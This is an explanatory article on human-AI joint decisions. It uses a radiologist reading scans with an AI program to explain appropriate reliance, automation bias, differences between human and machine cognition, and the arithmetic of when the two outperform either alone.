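# Differences between human and machine cognition and their consequences for human-AI collaboration

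## What a joint human-AI decision is and how it can fail

In a joint decision process, a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system both contribute to one decision, under an arrangement fixed in advance. In the most studied form, the AI system gives advice and the person makes the final decision. Researchers study when the two decide better together than either would alone, and what goes wrong when they do not.

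A radiologist is checking a chest scan for a nodule that could be an early cancer. A program has analysed the same image and shows its result beside it, either "suspicious" with a mark on one spot or "no finding". She can look again or compare the scan with last year's. She then signs one report, and the patient either comes back for a biopsy or goes home.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe this set-up as a judge-advisor system, in which the person is the judge and the machine's verdict is the advice. In the concurrent version, the radiologist sees the scan and the advice together. In the sequential version, she commits to a reading before seeing the advice and may then revise it. Only the sequential version leaves a record of what she would have decided unaided, which some definitions of good reliance require.

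### Following and rejecting advice

Reliance means acting on the machine's advice. If the radiologist orders a biopsy because the program marked a nodule, she has relied on it, whatever she thinks of the program. The advice may be right or wrong, and she may follow or reject it, so four outcomes are possible.

| | She follows the advice | She rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
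| The advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

A person shows appropriate reliance case by case. A radiologist who signs whatever the program displays will be right whenever the program is right, so with a very accurate program her record will look excellent. As Raees and Papangelis point out, she is merely complying. Her record doesn't show whether she could tell a good verdict from a bad one.

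The table does not show that researchers disagree about what counts as over-reliance. Suppose the radiologist had already read the scan as clear, the program then displayed "no finding", and there was a tumour. On what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, this is over-reliance, because she ended up agreeing with wrong advice. The "appropriateness" view, which dates from 2023, excludes every case in which her first reading already matches the advice, since such a case cannot show whether the advice influenced her. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) counts trust in a machine as over-reliance only when the machine's advice is worse than the answer the person would have reached alone, so it would not count this case either, because she and the program made the same mistake. The same decisions can therefore yield different rates of over-reliance,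 and readers need to know which definition a reported rate uses.

Automation bias is a way of working that can lead to over-reliance. The person uses the machine's output in place of her own search and checking. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians who accept an automated system's guidance and stop looking for evidence that would confirm it. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, distinguishes two kinds of error that follow. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong advice without verifying it, or despite contrary evidence. For example, the program marks an old scar as suspicious, and the radiologist orders a biopsy without opening last year's scan, which would show the same scar. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the program fails to mark a small tumour near the collarbone,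 and the radiologist does not check that area herself.

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* applies the same two errors to clinical decision support in general. They overlap when a program reports a result for every scan, because a mistaken "no finding" is both a missing flag and wrong advice.

Automation bias and over-reliance can each occur without the other. The radiologist may check the marked spot carefully, find the program's verdict plausible and wrongly accept it, which is over-reliance without automation bias. Or she may skip the check when the program happens to be right, in which case automation bias is present but no error is recorded. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the term more loosely, for any tendency to over-rely on an automated system. The narrower sense is more useful to a designer because it identifies the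 step that the person left out. A related term, automation complacency, refers to lax monitoring of a machine that has usually worked. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena.

Other people rely on AI too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave that name to the choice of a human forecaster over a more accurate statistical algorithm. A radiologist who overrules one correct mark by the program has under-relied once, and may have had a decent reason, such as a blurred image. She shows algorithm aversion if she would take a colleague's word over the program's even though the program reads scans at least as accurately. Preferring a colleague who reads scans better than the program does is not algorithm aversion.

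Two more terms describe the result for the hospital and its patients. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone use "human augmentation" for cases where the person with the machine does better than the person alone, and "human-AI synergy" for cases where the pair does better than either alone. Many papers call synergy "complementarity". *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which statistically pools the results of studies and updates itself as new ones appear, keeps both terms and measures synergy against whichever performs better alone, the person or the machine.

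Synergy is therefore the harder standard. If the radiologist gets more scans right with the program than without it, but the program alone would have got still more right, the process shows augmentation without synergy. Augmentation may be the fair test where a doctor has to sign every report, because the hospital can't let the program decide alone. If no doctor has to sign, a lack of synergy means that the hospital would get more correct readings by giving the whole job to whichever of the two is more accurate alone.

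### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), explain why trust should be distinguished from reliance. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable, while reliance is what she then does. Researchers have often asked users how much they trust a machine and taken the answer as a sign of how well they use it.

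Lee and See link trust, the attitude, to reliance, the behaviour, through a chain of steps taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. The radiologist believes that the program has caught nodules her colleagues missed, so she comes to trust it and intends to consult it on every scan. But on a night shift with a long queue, the program is slow to load and she does not open it, so she does not rely on it at all despite her high trust.

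People can also rely on a program without trusting it. A colleague who thinks poorly of the program may sign its verdicts because he has no time to do a full reading himself. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists several motives besides trust for relying on a machine, including saving time, reducing workload, avoiding risk and curiosity about what the system can do.

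A questionnaire can measure people's trust in an AI, but it cannot show whether they followed the right advice and rejected the wrong advice. To find that out, researchers have to record people's decisions and compare each one with the correct answer.

### Three sources of trouble

Suppose the program displays "no finding", the radiologist signs the report, and the patient has a tumour. This failure could have quite different causes.

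The person and the machine reason differently, so the machine may fail where no trained person would. In *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021) point out that people tend to judge how complex a task is by how hard they find it, which is a poor guide to machines. Multiplying two six-digit numbers is hard for a person and trivial for a computer, while recognising a friend in a photograph was for decades easy for a person and hard for a computer. Researchers now use the term "jagged capability" for a machine's mix of success on tasks people find hard and failure on tasks people find easy. The missed tumour may have been an obvious one, on an image unlike those in the program's training data. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes this hazard, in which a usually reliable system receives an unfamiliar input and still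 confidently predicts low risk. The difference in reasoning is also the reason to have two readers, because the program's advice could never correct the radiologist if both erred on exactly the same scans.

The user may expect the wrong things of the machine. The radiologist has watched the program find nodules of a few millimetres and concludes that it could not overlook a large one. Or she trusts it to find rib fractures because it finds nodules well, though nobody has tested it on fractures. Lee and See call trust functionally specific when it distinguishes between a machine's separate functions, and hers does not. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* includes a mismatch of trust or expectations between user and system in its definition of over-reliance, and adds that it is typically unintentional. Korteling and colleagues conclude that people who work with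 AI need an adequate mental model of it, an understanding of what it does well and badly. A better-informed radiologist might have used the same program without harm.

The developer may have trained the machine towards an aim other than the user's. Korteling and colleagues write that machines serve people without any "self-interest" or "own hidden agenda". A scan-reading program indeed has no interests, but somebody chose the score that its training improved, so its output may not be what the radiologist needs. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) uses the term "metrical determinism" for how the rules of evaluation implicitly determine which procedure is best. If the developer counted every error equally, a program that rarely flags anything could score well, because most scans show no tumour. The radiologist, however, would gladly accept several needless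 follow-ups to avoid one missed cancer. More training on the same score would not remove this difference between her aim and the one the program was trained towards.

It matters which of these causes is at work because their remedies have little in common. A course on the program's weak spots may correct radiologists' expectations, but it leaves the scoring rule unchanged. Radiologists would still need to learn which images the program gets wrong even if the scoring rule were improved.

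### Where the subject comes from

The oldest practical work is in human factors, the study of how people operate technical systems. Its cases came from cockpits, ships and control rooms. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and did not take over even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. They also describe the crew of the Royal Majesty, a cruise ship that drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation failed and then ran aground, and paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost their benefits.

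In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named both kinds of failure. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, and disuse is its neglect or underuse. They added a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people who remain. The concepts of over-reliance and under-reliance come from misuse and disuse. Skitka and Kathleen Mosier developed the idea of automation bias in the same research community, and their first experiments had students perform simulated flight tasks.

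Lessons from aviation should be applied to radiology with care, because the two systems differ in what happens by default. An autopilot acts unless someone stops it, whereas the scan program only advises, and nothing happens until the radiologist signs.

A separate line of research began with studies of prediction. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether an expert's informal judgement or a statistical rule predicts human behaviour more accurately. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), Grove and Meehl trace the comparison back to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted favourable factors for parolees in Illinois and compared the tally with the opinions of prison psychiatrists.

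As Recht reconstructs it, Meehl's question applies only when a decision has a small set of possible outcomes, the expert and the rule work from the same fixed data, and the two are compared only on average performance. Meehl thought the expert was indispensable for open-ended questions, and he granted that a clinician might notice a rare fact outside the data, such as a broken leg that keeps a regular filmgoer at home.

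Many practitioners replied that they used both judgment and equations and saw no conflict. Grove and Meehl answered with the example of an applicant to dental school. If the equation predicts that he will do well and the dean's committee predicts that he will do poorly, the school cannot both admit and reject him. Their argument applies to every joint decision process. Whenever the person and the machine disagree, there must be some way to settle which answer stands, and if the designer has not chosen a rule for this, the outcome depends on chance or habit. Combining the two may still be useful. A radiologist's judgment after seeing the program's answer has its own error rate, which can be compared with the program's and with that of her unaided judgment.

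Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, focus on that comparison. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed were published between 2023 and 2025, many of them at the field's main conferences. This research shifted attention from operators supervising machines to people weighing a machine's advice, and from general trust to whether a person accepts or rejects a particular recommendation.

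### The steps of a design or an assessment

Someone designing a joint decision process has to make a series of decisions, which someone judging an existing process can treat as questions.

1. Compare the errors. On one set of cases, record where the person is wrong, where the machine is wrong and how far the two tend to be wrong together, which statisticians would express as an error correlation. These figures show how much room there is for synergy before anyone builds an interface.
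2. Find out what users expect. Ask them where they think the machine will fail, compare their answers with its real failures, and look for things they know about a case but do not tell the machine.
3. Compare the aims. Establish what the developer trained the machine to do and where this departs from what the user wants.
4. Choose who decides. The person may decide every case with advice, or the designer may set up deferral, a rule that sends each case to the person or to the machine according to which should do better on it. The record of automation bias among pilots, clinicians and soldiers, and of over-reliance on language models (AI systems that produce text), bears on how much a human check is worth.
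5. Choose how to present the advice and what feedback to give. This includes whether the person commits to an answer first, and whether the machine displays a confidence figure. Such a figure helps only if it has good calibration, meaning that verdicts with a stated confidence of 80 per cent turn out right about 80 per cent of the time.
6. Test reliance before and during use, on cases with known answers that include wrong advice. Without wrong advice in the test, a radiologist who checks every scan and one who signs everything can produce the same results.

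## How human and machine cognition differ

Korteling and colleagues define intelligence without reference to people, as the capacity to realise complex goals, and argue that human intelligence is one form among many. Nervous systems evolved over more than a billion years to perceive, move and survive, while abstract reasoning is probably less than 100,000 years old. People therefore tie their shoelaces easily but struggle with sums that are trivial for a computer. Researchers call this mismatch Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Engineers work within the limits of physics and technology rather than those of evolution, so their machines need not have the same strengths and weaknesses as people.

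Korteling and colleagues wrote this in 2021, before fluent chatbots came into general use. Their general claim still holds, but several of their statements about what machines do well or badly are outdated.

### Speed and working memory

A nerve carries signals at no more than 120 metres per second, while signals in a computer travel at almost the speed of light. Korteling and colleagues put the capacity of human working memory, which holds what a person is consciously thinking about, at roughly 10 to 50 bits per second. These differences are of little use for predicting which tasks a machine can do. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues consider "reasoning" and "comprehension" meaningful terms for describing a machine, but find "working memory" and "processing speed" not very insightful.

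The difference in speed creates a bottleneck in joint work. A program may finish the day's scans while the radiologist is still on her first, but the hospital saves no time if she still reads every scan in full. To save time, she has to check less, which is safe only if she chooses the right places to do so.

A related advantage, according to Korteling and colleagues, is that once an AI system has acquired a skill, its owner can copy that skill to every similar system, whereas each radiologist has to train for years. But Tremblay, Marois and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Minds*, a review of 363 articles on human and artificial cognition, that every copy of a system repeats the same error, and that even different AI systems tend to make very similar mistakes, while people's mistakes vary more. A second radiologist may therefore catch what the first one missed, while a second copy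 of the program would miss the same thing.

Korteling and colleagues also expected AI systems to run little risk of misunderstanding one another, because engineers can connect them directly as parts of one system. However, Tremblay and colleagues describe a pair of language models in which one asks questions and the other answers. These models exchange sentences, much as people do, so the reasoning about direct connection doesn't apply to them.

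People and machines are more evenly matched in memory over months and years. People lose cognitive skills they don't practise, so a radiologist who hands all nodule detection to the program may be unable to take over when it fails. Korteling and colleagues say machines have much better retention. But a neural network can abruptly lose an old skill when its developer trains it on something new, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Newer training methods reduce this problem, according to Tremblay and colleagues, but a hospital would still be wise to retest the program on old cases after every update.

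### Learning from few examples or from vast data

A child hears about 36.5 million words in its first five years. By early 2024, developers were training large language models on an estimated 13 trillion tokens, each roughly a word. That is about 356,000 times as much language as the child hears, according to a comparison in Felin and Holweg's *Theory Is All You Need*.

The ratio exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the child does not learn from words alone. In *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) write that people can learn from a few examples because they have common sense about objects and other people, which comes from evolution, experience or both. For example, a radiologist who learns a new warning sign from a single case draws on years of studying anatomy. Tremblay and colleagues add that part of the gap may reflect timescale,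 since developers compress into a short period what a person takes in over a childhood.

Language models can also pick up a task from a handful of examples in the user's request, but this does not change their parameters, the numbers they acquired in training. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) still lists updating their knowledge among the things current models do badly. This matters to anyone who corrects a machine as part of their job. A junior colleague will probably remember if the radiologist explains why a mark was wrong, but a program she overrules will make the same mistake on the next such scan unless someone collects her corrections and uses them to retrain it.

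### Generalising to unfamiliar cases

Ilievski and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "generalisation", which cause confusion between psychologists and engineers. The word can mean the process of forming a general rule from examples, extending a rule to new situations or adapting it by analogy. It can mean the product of that process, such as a concept, a rule or a trained model. It can also mean an operator, which is the product applied to new data. For the radiologist, the process was her training, the product is her idea of what a nodule looks like, and the operator is that idea applied to the next patient's scan.

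Machine learning has well-developed mathematics that an operator can use, but most of it assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. Researchers use the "probably approximately correct" framework, for example, to analyze whether a model learned from a random sample will in most cases have a low error rate on further data of the same kind. If a hospital buys a different scanner or begins to screen younger patients, the assumption fails, and Ilievski and colleagues report that no general guarantee then exists.

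Korteling and colleagues thought people were better than machines at handling unforeseen circumstances. This is still true in 2026, though the difference is smaller. Tremblay and colleagues find that modern systems remain vulnerable when a situation differs significantly from their training. They also describe models trained on both images and text that can recognise some new concepts without specific training, by matching an image to a written description.

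Ilievski and colleagues write that for people and machines to work well together, the results of their generalisation must agree, even if the processes differ. This seems right for familiar cases, but the process also matters because it is evidence about which unfamiliar cases will go wrong. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* recounts a 2018 case in which a neural network classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. The network was more likely to output "malignant" when the picture contained a ruler, because rulers often appeared in the training photographs of malignant lesions. A dermatologist who compared only results would have been satisfied with it until a clinic that didn't photograph rulers started using it.

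### Consistency between repeated answers

Korteling and colleagues call AI systems more stable than people because they are free of stress and emotion. This is true of a program that applies one fixed calculation to a scan, since it will return the same result at any time of day, but not of language models. A language model generates text by repeatedly choosing the next word according to calculated probabilities. Many systems make that choice partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers.

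Changes to a question that don't affect its answer can also make models less accurate. The Yale Review describes tests by researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, five of them a bit small. The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the total, which is 190. In 2025, all the models they tested did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals.

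Language models also share some of the human biases that Korteling and colleagues hoped machines would offset. Tremblay and colleagues cite an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one has seen. GPT-4 and Claude produced significantly different financial forecasts depending on whether they had first received a high or a low figure, and instructions meant to prevent this had limited success. If a doctor mentions her own estimate when she asks a language model for a second opinion, the answer may therefore lean towards her estimate.

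A user can test a model's answer with little effort by asking again in different words and leaving out her own view. If the answers differ, she should not rely on either without checking. Matching answers are less informative, because a model can repeat the same error under every wording.

### Bodily and social experience

Korteling and colleagues listed interpreting human language among the tasks that were difficult for AI systems, because it requires an extensive frame of reference. AI has since improved at this. Using a three-tier classification adapted from earlier work, Mineault and colleagues put understanding and producing language in the top tier, where AI is highly capable and in some cases superhuman. They put empathy and reasoning about other people's minds in the lowest tier.

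The lowest tier covers areas that developers have rarely explored, so it does not mean that machines score zero there. Zhou and colleagues found that models that write out intermediate steps before answering do better at "mind modelling", or working out what somebody else believes. In a standard test of this ability, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and then Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands false beliefs will predict that Sally will look in the basket.

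Passing such tests does not give a machine experience of the world. According to The Yale Review, people have bodies, seek out information and care about the results of their actions, while a language model has learned from text that others wrote. The radiologist, for example, can notice that the patient winces, ask when the pain began and hear from a nurse that he used to work with asbestos, but the program receives only an image. Some of her advantage therefore comes more from information than from intelligence, and it would shrink if somebody entered those facts into the system.

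### Knowing when one may be wrong

Metacognition is the ability to monitor and correct one's own thinking. According to The Yale Review, current AI systems lack a sense of when they should be confident or uncertain, so a summary of a book that doesn't exist can sound as authoritative as an accurate summary of a real one.

In an example from programming, Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a web page for practising three chess endgames, each with checkmate in one move. The models wrote competent code for a board with movable pieces, but most often they filled it with impossible positions. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check. The program could have tested each position with a chess library it had already loaded. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may well manage the task, but they are more interested in the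 type of mistake, because a novice programmer might have struggled with the board but would have checked that the exercises worked.

Success rates fall as tasks get longer, but the pattern of decline differs between people and models. If a model ran the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of work, the tasks it completes 80 per cent of the time would be about 0.32 times as long as those it completes half the time (ln 0.8 divided by ln 0.5). The actual ratio is about 0.2 for leading models since GPT-4 and 0.04 for people. A lower ratio means that the risk per minute falls more steeply as the work goes on. Mineault and colleagues take the lower ratio for people as a sign that they notice their mistakes and recover from them. The numbers are consistent with that, but a mixed group of strong and weak performers would produce a similar pattern, because the weak ones fail early.

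People don't have reliable self-knowledge either. Tremblay and colleagues review evidence that people overestimate their abilities in fields where they lack expertise, and that they often invent reasons for a decision after making it. But human errors tend to cluster around fatigue, stress and difficult cases, so the radiologist can ask a colleague to recheck whatever she read at the end of a night shift. The program's errors don't follow this pattern, so they seem unpredictable to the people working with it.

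### Measuring jagged capability

Together, these differences produce jagged capability. Jaggedness is always relative to people, and Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) developed a way to measure it in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. People's abilities are uneven too, so a machine counts as smooth under this measure if its strengths and weaknesses match those of a human population.

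For each task they take the model's score $x$, subtract the human average $\mu$ and divide by the human standard deviation $\sigma$, a measure of how widely people's scores spread:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A $z$ of 2 means that the model is two standard deviations above the average person. The values are capped, for example at 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman skill does not outweigh the rest. The list of $z$ values is the jaggedness profile. Its standard deviation is the jaggedness index, which is 0 if the model has the same $z$ on every task. The worked example uses two tests, a mathematics contest and a set of visual puzzles.

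| | Human average | Standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics, out of 15) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

The index fell because the newer model gained much more on the puzzles than on the mathematics contest, where it had little room to improve. Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and two tests are too few to characterise a model. Even a model that answered everything correctly would have a $z$ of 2.50 on the contest and 1.57 on the puzzles, and so an index of about 0.47, although it had no weakness on either test. This is because the index partly reflects how hard people find each test and which people took it. The contest average, for example, comes from an expert group.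 For deciding which tasks to give a machine, the profile is more useful than the index because it shows where the machine is weak.

Mineault and colleagues propose that valleys in AI ability exist because progress concentrates where training data and evaluation metrics are plentiful and stalls where they are thin. The internet contains a great deal of what people wrote but little record of how they came to write it, such as when they doubted a first idea and dropped it. Gaps in abilities that leave so little record persist because developers improve what they measure. The three researchers reviewed the tests that accompanied the releases of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 and found that these abilities were substantially under-represented.

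This explanation is plausible but isn't established. It relies on the fact that models do well at what developers measure, but that may partly be because developers choose tests on which their models have begun to succeed. The gains in mind modelling that Zhou and colleagues found also suggest that training for step-by-step reasoning can improve abilities well outside mathematics. Still, the explanation gives designers a rule of thumb that trouble is likely in the parts of a job that leave few written records. For example, a hospital archive holds radiologists' final reports, but it seldom records why a radiologist looked twice at a scan that she then reported as clear.

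### Ability profiles

A model's overall test score does little to predict whether it will answer a particular question correctly. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, scored 79.8 per cent on the same kind of mathematics contest, but that figure does not distinguish the easiest problem from the hardest. Zhou and colleagues set out to predict success on individual questions, including kinds the model has not met before. Their Cambridge-led study appeared in *Nature* on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

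Their method rates the question and the machine on the same 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how much there is to do, since ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one. Written rubrics describe the levels of each scale, from 0 (no demand) to "5 or above". A language model used these rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and its ratings were checked against people's.

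The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions. For each scale, they plotted how often each model succeeded at each level of demand and derived the model's ability level from the curve. A model's 18 levels together form its ability profile. In their simplified example with four scales, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because the question demands level 4 on the second scale and the system only reaches 2.

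To predict results, they trained a small statistical model, called an assessor, on the demand levels and the record of successes and failures. It predicted results better than assessors that used the raw text of the questions, especially on new tasks and new benchmarks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same demand levels to estimate the risk of failure before a model answers. In a joint decision process, such an estimate could indicate which cases a person should take.

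The profiles are also relevant to the old debate over whether AI systems can reason. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, both sides were partly right, because some tests of "reasoning" required only basic problem-solving while others required advanced logic, abstraction and specialist knowledge. A model at level 3 passes the first kind of test but fails the second.

A hospital could make only limited use of this. Zhou and colleagues chose their scales to suit language models, so a program that reads scans would need its own. Each new model also needs a new profile, though the procedure is automatic. And predictions that are good on average will still be wrong in some individual cases, which are the ones the radiologist has to worry about.

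### Whether the two differ in kind

Felin and Holweg believe that human and machine cognition differ fundamentally. They describe a language model as backward-looking because it learns which words tend to go together in existing text and produces new arrangements of them. A person, by contrast, can hold a belief that has no good evidence yet, work out what would have to be true for it to be right, and run an experiment to find out. They call the gap between the belief and the available evidence a "data-belief asymmetry".

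Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. Around 1900 the evidence was discouraging. The scientist Joseph LeConte had observed that no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly, the pioneer Otto Lilienthal had died in a crash, and Samuel Langley's public attempt failed nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded. The brothers still believed flight was possible and divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering. To solve lift, they built a wind tunnel and tested wing shapes, which gave them data no one had before. In a thought experiment, Felin and Holweg also argue that a language model trained on everything written up to 1633 would have rejected Galileo's claim that the earth goes round the sun, because most of the texts contradicted it.

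Tremblay and colleagues respond that this contrast overrates human thought, which, on their reading of the research, also relies mostly on statistical patterns, rough approximation and past experience. For example, if no police dogs are vicious and some highly trained dogs are vicious, then some highly trained dogs are not police dogs. Most people reject this conclusion because it conflicts with what they believe about police dogs. Tremblay and colleagues still accept that current AI systems differ from people in lacking a body, self-reflective consciousness and goals of their own.

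Some of the evidence each side cites does little to show which is right. Felin and Holweg point out that language models do much worse on well-known reasoning puzzles when the wording changes slightly. Tremblay and colleagues report the same weakness. GPT-4 solved a famous probability puzzle about a woman called Linda, but did significantly worse when researchers renamed her Bob. But the police dogs example shows that people can also be misled by the content of an argument whose logic they ought to follow. Both sides agree that language models fail on reworded puzzles, but they disagree about how much better people are.

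New problems make a better test. Felin and Holweg cite the ARC puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet designed in 2019 so that memorised answers would not help, and they judged that the models of early 2024 were relying on memory. Morris and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro scores 75 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, compared with a human average of 64.2 per cent. This is strong evidence against the claim that language models can only restate what they have read, although developers have had years to train for puzzles in this format. Felin and Holweg limited their claim to past and current AI, and this part of it is now out of date.

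Felin and Holweg's argument about forming new theories is harder to assess. They concede that they picked the Wright brothers with hindsight, and most people who held on to an unsupported belief about flight never flew. Nearly everyone in 1633 would also have sided against Galileo, so the thought experiment compares a machine with one exceptional man. A real test would be to train a model only on texts from before some discovery and see whether it proposed the right experiment. Mineault and colleagues still list generating genuinely novel explanations among the weaknesses of AI in 2026, which gives Felin and Holweg some support but does not show that the weakness is permanent.

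A designer can proceed without settling whether human and machine cognition differ in kind, since two readers who work by similar principles can still fail on different scans. But Felin and Holweg's account suggests that the person should be free to gather new evidence. If the radiologist suspects a tumour where the program displays "no finding", her suspicion alone is weak evidence against an accurate program, but she can order a different kind of scan to give both of them new evidence.

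## Calculating whether a person and a machine can do better together

Suppose a hospital collects 1,000 scans and later establishes the right answer for each through biopsies and follow-up. The radiologist and the program each assess every scan independently, and the hospital tallies which of them was right on each scan.

| | Program right | Program wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 650 | 100 | 750 |
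| Radiologist wrong | 170 | 80 | 250 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

The radiologist alone scores 75 per cent and the program alone 82 per cent. Because the only possible answers are "suspicious" and "no finding", they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, and they disagree on the other 270 scans. A perfect selector, an imaginary judge who picks the right answer whenever either of them has it, would score 92 per cent and fail only on the 80 scans that both get wrong.

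### Opportunity, risk and error correlation

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) names the two kinds of disagreement. The opportunity, here 10 per cent, is the share of cases in which only the person is right, so using her answer would correct the machine's error. The risk, here 17 per cent, is the share in which only the machine is right, so using her answer would replace a correct one. Choosing between the two answers can improve on the more accurate party by at most the smaller of these figures, which here means a gain of 10 points, from 82 to 92 per cent.

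The two accuracy scores alone don't determine the opportunity. If the radiologist's errors had nothing to do with the program's, they would both be wrong on 25 per cent of 18 per cent of the scans, which is 45. In fact they are both wrong on 80. Each of the 35 extra shared errors takes one scan away from the opportunity, which would otherwise be 135, and one from the risk, which would otherwise be 205. The correlation of their errors, which is the same as the correlation of their correct answers, expresses this overlap as one number:

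$$\phi = \frac{0.65 \times 0.08 - 0.10 \times 0.17}{\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 \times 0.82 \times 0.18}} \approx 0.21$$

With the same two accuracies, the correlation could lie anywhere between −0.27 and 0.81.

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Only radiologist right | Only program right | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.27 | 0 | 180 | 250 | 100% |
| 0 | 45 | 135 | 205 | 95.5% |
| 0.21 | 80 | 100 | 170 | 92% |
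| 0.81 | 180 | 0 | 70 | 82% |

At 0.81, the radiologist misreads every scan that the program misreads, so she can't correct any of its errors. At any lower value she could correct some of them, although the benefit may be too small to be worth her time.

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) claim a stricter cut-off, a critical correlation above which no way of combining two answers by confidence can produce synergy. Their formulas fail when checked. For the radiologist and the program, the formula gives a cut-off of about 2.2, although no correlation can exceed 1. They describe the formula as exact only for accuracies near 50 per cent, but they also say that two parties who are each 80 per cent accurate need a correlation below 0.8, whereas the formula gives 3.2. They also claim that above the cut-off every method does strictly worse than the better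 party, but always using the better party's answer is itself a method and does exactly as well. Another of their theorems would guarantee a gain of about 20 percentage points in some cases where the better party is wrong only 18 per cent of the time. These thresholds are unreliable, and a designer can calculate the opportunity directly from the four counts in the first table.

### What the radiologist does when they disagree

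The hospital doesn't have a perfect selector. It has a radiologist who reads the scan, sees the program's answer and then decides. Let $k$ be the share of the 100 scans on which she keeps her right answer although the program contradicts it, and $f$ the share of the 170 on which she drops her wrong answer and adopts the program's right one. To measure $k$ and $f$, the hospital has to record her first reading as well as her final one. If she leaves agreed answers alone, the number of scans she gets right with the program is

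$$650 + 100k + 170f$$

She beats the program if this exceeds 820, which means

$$100k > 170(1 - f)$$

The left side is the number of the program's errors that she corrects, and the right side is the number of its correct answers that she overrides. With $k = 0.5$ and $f = 0.6$, she corrects 50 and overrides 68, so she gets 802 answers right. That is 52 more than she would get right alone but 18 fewer than the program would, so the process shows augmentation without synergy.

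| What she does | k | f | Scans right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the program | 1 | 0 | 750 |
| Accepts everything it displays | 0 | 1 | 820 |
| Main example | 0.5 | 0.6 | 802 |
| Right in 60% of disagreements of either kind | 0.6 | 0.6 | 812 |
| Usually follows it and catches some errors | 0.4 | 0.8 | 826 |
| Right in 80% of disagreements of either kind | 0.8 | 0.8 | 866 |
| Perfect selector | 1 | 1 | 920 |

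A radiologist who picks the right side in 60 per cent of disagreements still does worse than the program, which is right in 170 of the 270 disagreements, or 63 per cent. She could match that rate by always accepting its answer. In the main example she gets 152 of them right, or 56 per cent. But a radiologist who gives up her right answer on 60 of the 100 scans that only she had read correctly can still beat the program, provided that she rarely overrides it when it is right.

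### The conditions for synergy and seven clinical studies

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) turn this arithmetic into general conditions. They call the inequality above Human Correction. It holds if the machine is wrong more often than right in the cases where the final decision follows the person's answer over the machine's. Algorithmic Correction is the same condition with the person and machine swapped, and in the example it requires $170f > 100(1 - k)$. If answers that the person and machine agree on always stand, there is synergy exactly when both conditions hold. When the machine is more accurate than the person, Human Correction is enough, because a team that beats the machine also beats the person.

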